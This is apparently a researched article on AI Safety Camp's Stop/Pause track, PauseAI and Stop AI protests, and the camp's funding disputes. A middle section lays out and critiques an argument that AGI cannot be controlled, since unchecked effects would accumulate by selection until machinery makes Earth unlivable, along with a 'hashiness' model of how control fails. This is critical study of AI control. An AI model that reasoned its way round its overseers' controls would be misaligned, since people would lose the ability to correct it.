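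PauseAI's protests are small but probably growing. PauseAI counted 300 people at the London march in February 2026, which it calls the largest AI safety protest up to then. Phil Hazelden, a programmer, disliked most of the speeches. PauseAI's leaders were happier with the march, and reported that people who had come because of AI's present harms ended the day supporting a pause. On 21 November, PauseAI's British branch marched through London again. Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reported hundreds of marchers, and Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026) reported about 1,000.

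Money is a more immediate problem. PauseAI has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, and its leaders warned in mid-2026 that its funds would run out in October. They said $300,000 a year would keep the central team going, about $1 million would pay for their planned expansion, and $3.5 million would also cover senior lobbyists and the first paid advertising. The British branch was still active for the November march, but local groups mostly support themselves, so this does not show that the central organisation found the money.

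### Stop AI on trial

On 22 February 2025, Stop AI protesters chained and locked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco while the camp's team was handing out flyers in the city. The camp's account of the team's work does not include the blockade. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of Stop AI's main organisers, became the group's first member to stand trial in San Francisco. In June 2026 a jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's office. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail. She had about a week left after time already served, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026).

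Activists sometimes welcome a trial because it gives them an audience. Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco* reports that the defence tried to make OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testify. It also reports that OpenAI locked down its offices on the day a co-defendant missed a hearing, because of threats that the authorities linked to him. Stop AI's protests are nonviolent, but a threat by one person can discredit everyone who makes similar demands.

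Gazetteer SF concluded that Stop AI had struggled to gain traction in San Francisco even as public anger about data centres and AI grew. Larger organisations have begun to use that anger. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that on 20 October 2026, protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters joined a nationwide action for a freeze on rapid AI development and for new laws. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including the nurses' union National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Women's March, but not PauseAI or Stop AI. Groups with far more members than PauseAI or Stop AI therefore now make a similar demand, though they may have reached it on their own.

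### Can protest slow AI?

The best evidence that marches can change policy comes from rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held across the country on 15 April 2009. The economist Andreas Madestam and colleagues compared places where rain kept people at home with similar places that stayed dry. Republicans later won more votes in the dry places, and their representatives voted more conservatively. Since rain falls on conservative and liberal towns alike, the rallies probably caused much of the difference.

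The Tea Party, however, had a major party ready to adopt its demands and an election the following year, while PauseAI needs rival governments to agree. PauseAI's leaders acknowledge that countries restricted human cloning without a mass movement, but argue that AI is too profitable for governments to restrict it without public pressure.

Blockades have a weaker record. In experiments by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, people who read about disruptive protests, such as blocking traffic, supported the cause less than people who read about milder ones. In later experiments by Brent Simpson and colleagues, however, a radical group made a moderate group with the same aims more popular. If that holds for AI, Stop AI's blockades could help PauseAI, but only if the public can tell the two groups apart. Concerned about this, PauseAI has promised to publicly disown anyone who advocates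 violence.

The evidence specific to AI is mostly anecdotal. According to Petillo on Into AI Safety, a policymaker in Washington told a PauseAI lobbyist that ten letters from constituents in a week would change the policymaker's view of what to do. A state legislator gave Petillo a similar number. Neither promised anything specific, and it is easy to give a visitor a low number. A participant in the 2026 Washington conference thought staffers asked good questions, but noticed little outside interest in the protest at the Capitol.

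Williams worried that legislators who hear urgent warnings now might stop listening before the danger is greatest. *Assessing the Potential of Congressional Messaging Campaigns for AIS* recommends explaining the possible harms without saying when they will happen. Leaving out dates avoids failed predictions, but it also gives legislators less reason to act soon.

Another common objection is that no pause could last long enough for safety research to catch up. Petillo answers that even a five-minute pause would be valuable if governments really enforced it, because they would first have had to talk to each other, agree on terms and find a way to check compliance. They could use the same arrangements for a longer pause. This is a good argument for a treaty, but it makes the campaigners' task look harder, because governments would have to complete all the difficult steps before even a short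 pause.

Projects planned for the 11th edition of the camp, in 2026, were to examine some of these questions directly. Petillo proposed a model of the steps that could lead to a treaty and how they affect one another. Ananthi Al Ramiah planned survey experiments to find out which messages increase public demand for responsible AI and which make a campaign look fake. Ambitions for video had become more modest, with a goal of 1,000 subscribers for a new channel on the risk of losing control of AI.

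## The dispute over the organiser, project quality and funding

Stop AI's call for a permanent ban and Ellen's case for the track both draw on the claim that nobody could keep AGI safe indefinitely. Many people in AI safety think the argument for this claim is wrong, and at least one potential donor refused to support the camp because of how Ellen argues for the claim. Others objected to the quality of recent projects or to Ellen's activism.

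### Why Ellen and Landry think AGI is uncontrollable

The argument concerns machinery that can do every job needed to keep itself running, from making chips to supplying its own power. It goes like this:

1. More capable machinery needs more parts that process information.
2. The ways these parts can affect one another and their surroundings multiply faster than the parts do. Ten parts form 45 pairs, a hundred form 4,950, and the number of larger groups grows faster still.
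3. To keep the machinery safe, a control system has to detect its effects, predict where they lead, and correct the harmful ones. It can follow only some of the possible effects, and its share shrinks as the machinery grows.
4. Some of the effects it misses help the parts that cause them to last or multiply. Those parts become more common, as useful mutations do in a species, even if no part has a goal.
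5. Machines don't need the air, water or temperatures that people need. Changes that suit the machinery accumulate until people can no longer survive.

Steps 1 to 3 show at most that control would be incomplete. The conclusion that everyone dies depends on steps 4 and 5.

One critic asked why missed effects would accumulate. The critic noted that semiconductor factories are complicated too, but people and automatic systems notice and fix faults, and the workers survive. Ellen answered that the factories are safe partly because they need people. A factory that harmed too many workers would run out of them, and so would its suppliers. Fully self-sustaining machinery wouldn't need workers, so only its control system would protect people. This answers the example well, but it doesn't show that the control system must fail.

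The same critic compared the argument with one by Dan Hendrycks, who also expects natural selection to act on AI systems but thinks people can counter it, for example by carefully designing the systems' motivations. If harmless systems spread more easily than dangerous ones, selection would favour people. Ellen replied that Hendrycks considers whole AI agents competing for resources, while selection also works on the physical parts inside them.

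### The hashiness model

Landry wrote the original reasoning in a private notation that few researchers can read. Ellen stopped calling it a "proof" because readers expected mathematics, and agreed that insisting that alignment researchers learn Landry's system would have been a warning sign. Landry instead worked out a simpler version in conversation with the researcher Anders Sandberg, who needed about eight hours to grasp it. An AISC10 team then tried to turn this version into mathematics.

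In the project proposal *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, Sandberg suggests representing the AGI and its control system as functions that turn one string of zeros and ones into another. Each function has a circuit complexity, which is roughly the number of basic logical operations needed to compute it, and a "hashiness", which is how thoroughly it mixes its input. The name comes from hashes like those in the MILD specification, which change completely after a small edit to the input.

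Suppose some outputs are safe and others deadly. If the function mixes very little, similar inputs give similar outputs, and a simple rule can block the deadly ones. If it mixes thoroughly, safe and deadly outputs are interspersed, and a control system simpler than the AGI may have no quick way to tell them apart. The model is meant to show how quickly control becomes harder as complexity and hashiness (how thoroughly the function mixes) increase.

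The result's relevance depends on how much a real AGI would resemble a hash function, which spreads the effect of a small change throughout its output. Engineers usually try to do the opposite and keep small faults from spreading. Ellen hoped to prove the result even for systems that mix information much less than cryptographic hashes do.

The proposal acknowledged that nobody had yet proved such a theorem, and promised at least one draft paper by April 2025. The team consisted of Thibaud Veron and Aybars Kocoglu, with Ellen as project lead, Sandberg as research lead and Landry as supervisor. The camp's summary calls their work a first, exploratory step and mentions neither a theorem nor a paper. The question in the summary is whether the resources needed for control grow linearly or exponentially, or jump abruptly at some point. Ellen's argument depends on the answer, because control might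 remain feasible if they grow linearly.

The critic who raised the factory example expected a sound but limited result, similar to Rice's theorem, which shows that no general method can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property. But programmers can still verify particular programs. Similarly, a proof that nobody can control every possible AGI would leave open whether somebody could build a controllable one.

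### Could a powerful enough system control itself?

Lucius Bushnaq, who now researches the inner workings of AI models, discussed the argument with Ellen and Landry while attending the 6th edition in 2022. As Ellen recalls it, Bushnaq thought a superintelligence would be powerful enough to control any effect that evolution could select for. Ellen answered that more power requires more parts, which create more effects to control, so the gap between what the system can control and what it would need to control widens.

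A physicist proposed a more specific defence, very good error correction, meaning methods that detect and repair corrupted data. In a comment on *The Control Problem*, Ellen replied that people with backgrounds in pure mathematics or physics often lack a practical understanding of error correction.

Ellen's replies don't fully answer the objection. They may show that no control system can predict every effect, but a system can repair altered copies of its instructions by comparing each copy with the original, without predicting what the altered copies would have done. Ellen and Landry would have to show that enough dangerous changes get past such defences, and the toy model does not show this.

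### Complaints about Ellen's arguments

AISC9 began without funding. In January 2024, Ellen and Linsefors warned in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024) that they would not run another edition unless they raised money. Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, replied that there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason to refuse. One of Kwa's concerns was that Ellen kept sharing Landry's writing, which Kwa was 90% sure was "crankery". Kwa cited a similar opinion from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Kwa worried that Ellen could not tell good research from bad, which an organiser must do to choose projects, but later clarified that this was not an attack on Ellen's character.

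Ellen replied that negative reactions are a poor test of an argument, because readers may reject one that is unfamiliar or badly explained. Ellen pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given Landry's work $170,000 and that Sandberg had spent six hours discussing it. But Ellen conceded part of the complaint in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, writing "I should not have shared some of those linkposts". The linkposts were unpolished and did not guide readers through the reasoning.

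Linsefors was still trying to understand why Ellen believed alignment was impossible, but thought this mattered little for the camp, since most projects were in Linsefors's own stream. Bushnaq, who had just donated €5,000, also considered Ellen's technical posts cranky. But Ellen had also been writing such posts during the 6th edition, which Bushnaq had found "fantastic".

The dispute resumed in the winter of 2024 to 2025, when the camp was raising money for its 11th edition. One commenter who might have covered the shortfall refused to, mainly because of Ellen. The commenter thought Ellen made incomprehensible arguments with great confidence, even after people had spent many hours explaining what was wrong with them. The commenter also knew of three or four conversations in which people had hesitated to join the camp because of Ellen. Another participant doubted that this kept many people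 away. The rise in applications for AISC10 supports that view, but the camp may still have lost experienced researchers who had followed the dispute.

Bushnaq supported the camp again but rejected Landry's argument. Ellen complained that critics called the argument unconvincing without identifying a flaw. It is fair to ask for one from someone who has understood the argument, but readers who can't follow it have no way to find a flaw. This is a good reason to write the argument in standard mathematics, as the AISC10 team set out to do.

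### Complaints about newer projects and leads

Oliver Habryka evaluated the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported earlier editions, and recommended against funding it. He was unexcited by almost all the project leads and research directions planned for what was probably the 2023 edition, though he considered a grant for just the few promising teams. He still thought well of the fund's earlier grants, but believed the quality of the leads had fallen markedly. He also gave less weight to the camp's past success because it now relied more heavily on its leads. According to Ellen, Habryka also had little interest in the stream that became the Stop/Pause track, but his published explanation concerns the programme as a whole.

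Kwa noted that all but two of the papers on the camp's fundraising page dated from 2021 or earlier, and that neither of the two newer ones had appeared at a top conference. Kwa also thought the best applicants now went to MATS, a more prestigious full-time programme with well-known mentors. Bushnaq pointed out that the page listed only eight papers since 2018, so two recent ones hardly showed a decline.

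Linsefors agreed that the average participant was less talented than at MATS, but said this was deliberate. The camp accepts people whom selective programmes overlook or who cannot stop working for several months, and some of them later get into MATS. It mainly gives participants experience, so most alumni publications come later and don't appear on the list. The organisers put the camp's cost at $600 to $3,000 per participant, compared with a guess of about $50,000 at MATS, which would make MATS roughly 17 to 83 times as expensive.

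Linsefors replied that Habryka's assessment was one person's opinion, that anyone looking at such a varied list would dislike most of it, and that even a poor project could teach people more than they would learn alone. Linsefors also mentioned a participant who regretted joining and could have learned more elsewhere. Chris Leong, who led an AISC10 project, valued the camp but wanted stricter selection because newcomers cannot always judge which projects are worthwhile.

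Two people from the Stop/Pause track defended the low entry bar under Ellen's appeal for the 11th edition. Tristan Williams, who led the congressional messaging project, was probably too inexperienced to lead a project at SPAR, another part-time programme. Two members of Williams's team went on to focus on AI safety. Marcel Mir Teijeiro worked on dataset transparency at AISC9 straight after a law degree, then led the AISC10 law course. The transparency project led to a submission to the EU's AI Office, and Mir Teijeiro was about to start work at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Brussels. Both cases show that the track can train people, but they don't address Habryka's doubts about the quality of the projects.

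### Complaints about activism

One former participant refused to donate because of Ellen's campaigning against AI art and support for stopping AI. This person valued technical safety research but thought that promoting such campaigns probably made the camp harmful overall. The commenter who had refused to cover the shortfall disagreed, calling the goal of stopping AI reasonable. Dropping the Stop/Pause track would therefore have satisfied the former participant but would not have addressed the commenter's main complaint.

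A 2021 alumnus had made a more detailed version of the complaint in January 2024, noting that three of the four AISC9 projects in the track involved politics, advocacy or communication. The alumnus said that such projects, done badly, could make AI safety researchers look uninformed or careless, and that newcomers might not realise how unusual Ellen's views were. The alumnus would rather have seen a report on how lawyers and coders could stop companies using people's data than an attempt to build an underground coalition, but still thought the camp was probably good on balance.

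Ellen replied that each project had a carefully limited scope. The congressional project, for example, would assess messaging campaigns rather than run one. This understated the plan, whose last stage was to launch a campaign if time allowed. But Ellen had considered the project borderline and approved it only on condition that the lead recruit people with experience in policy communication.

Linsefors, who supported the track's projects, acknowledged that Ellen's image was making it harder to get funding, and suggested that worried donors give anonymously. Replacing Ellen was not a realistic option, because Ellen had stayed while other organisers came and went. Linsefors estimated that without somebody so committed, the camp would have about a 50% chance of closing each year.

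Another suggestion was to raise money separately for technical research and advocacy. Ellen feared this would split the organisers into competing factions, and noted that they spend at least half their time on work that serves every project.

Activism does not explain every refusal to fund the camp. A former participant speculated that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, could not take the political risk of supporting it. The head of the team that had evaluated the camp replied that the leaders' involvement in Stop AI protests had not affected the decision, but did not give the actual reasons.

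### The Arb Research assessment

The organisers commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, a consultancy, to show that donations were worthwhile. In January 2024, Arb gave a preliminary estimate that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 it received.

Kwa objected that Arb's assessment was not independent. Another commenter added that evaluators rarely criticise a paying client strongly, even if they expect no further work. Linsefors said the organisers had asked for an honest evaluation and would want to know about bad results. Ellen shared the concern and advised readers to take the report "with a grain of salt". The main evaluator, Sam Holton, had no connection with the camp, but another member of Arb had attended early editions. Ellen's fundraising page also lists Arb among the organisations that grew out of conversations at the camp, so the firm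 had reasons besides its fee to be sympathetic.

The estimate has other weaknesses. Kwa noted that a few researchers produce most of the valuable work, so a simple count is a poor measure of impact. Some alumni would also have entered the field without the camp. One alumnus thought it had brought forward their full-time work in AI safety by at least 18 months, and another by at least a year. Bringing someone into the field sooner is valuable, but less so than adding a researcher who would never have joined otherwise. Linsefors had asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni about this for a second report.

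The figure is almost irrelevant to the Stop/Pause track. Arb published it when the AISC9 projects had barely started. It also measures the number of researchers, whereas the track tries to restrict companies, so a successful lawsuit or campaign would not improve it. Ellen regards some of the camp's career successes as failures. The alumni include people who went to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which Ellen told donors was a reason not to give.

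### Money and later editions

The camp's income has varied widely. In 2021 it received $85,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and $35,000 from another funder. Since then it has depended more on private donors.

| Edition | Money raised |
|---|---|
| AISC9 (2024) | None when it began |
| AISC10 (2025) | $103,000: $65,500 through Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
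| 11th (2026) | About $6,000 shortly before the February 2025 deadline; no final total is public |

AISC10 raised about $3,200 for each of its 32 projects. The Manifund campaign nearly failed, and the organisers had to ask the site for two more weeks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did not make its main grant, explaining that it had about 100 projects to consider and that money had become scarcer. The research on uncontrollability received two grants from the same fund totalling $305,000, almost three times what AISC10 raised.

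For the 11th edition, $15,000 would have let the organisers support ten projects without running a full camp. They needed $40,000 for a full edition of 25 projects, $70,000 to add a third organiser, and $300,000 to pay participants as well. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who publishes recommendations for donors, had named the camp his first choice among programmes that bring people into AI safety. Bushnaq gave $500 early in the campaign and another $5,000 about nine months later.

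The organisers later recruited teams for the 11th edition in 2026, and Manifund lists donations to a 12th. The camp has therefore continued despite its January 2024 warning, but it is unclear whether the next edition will start in January 2027.
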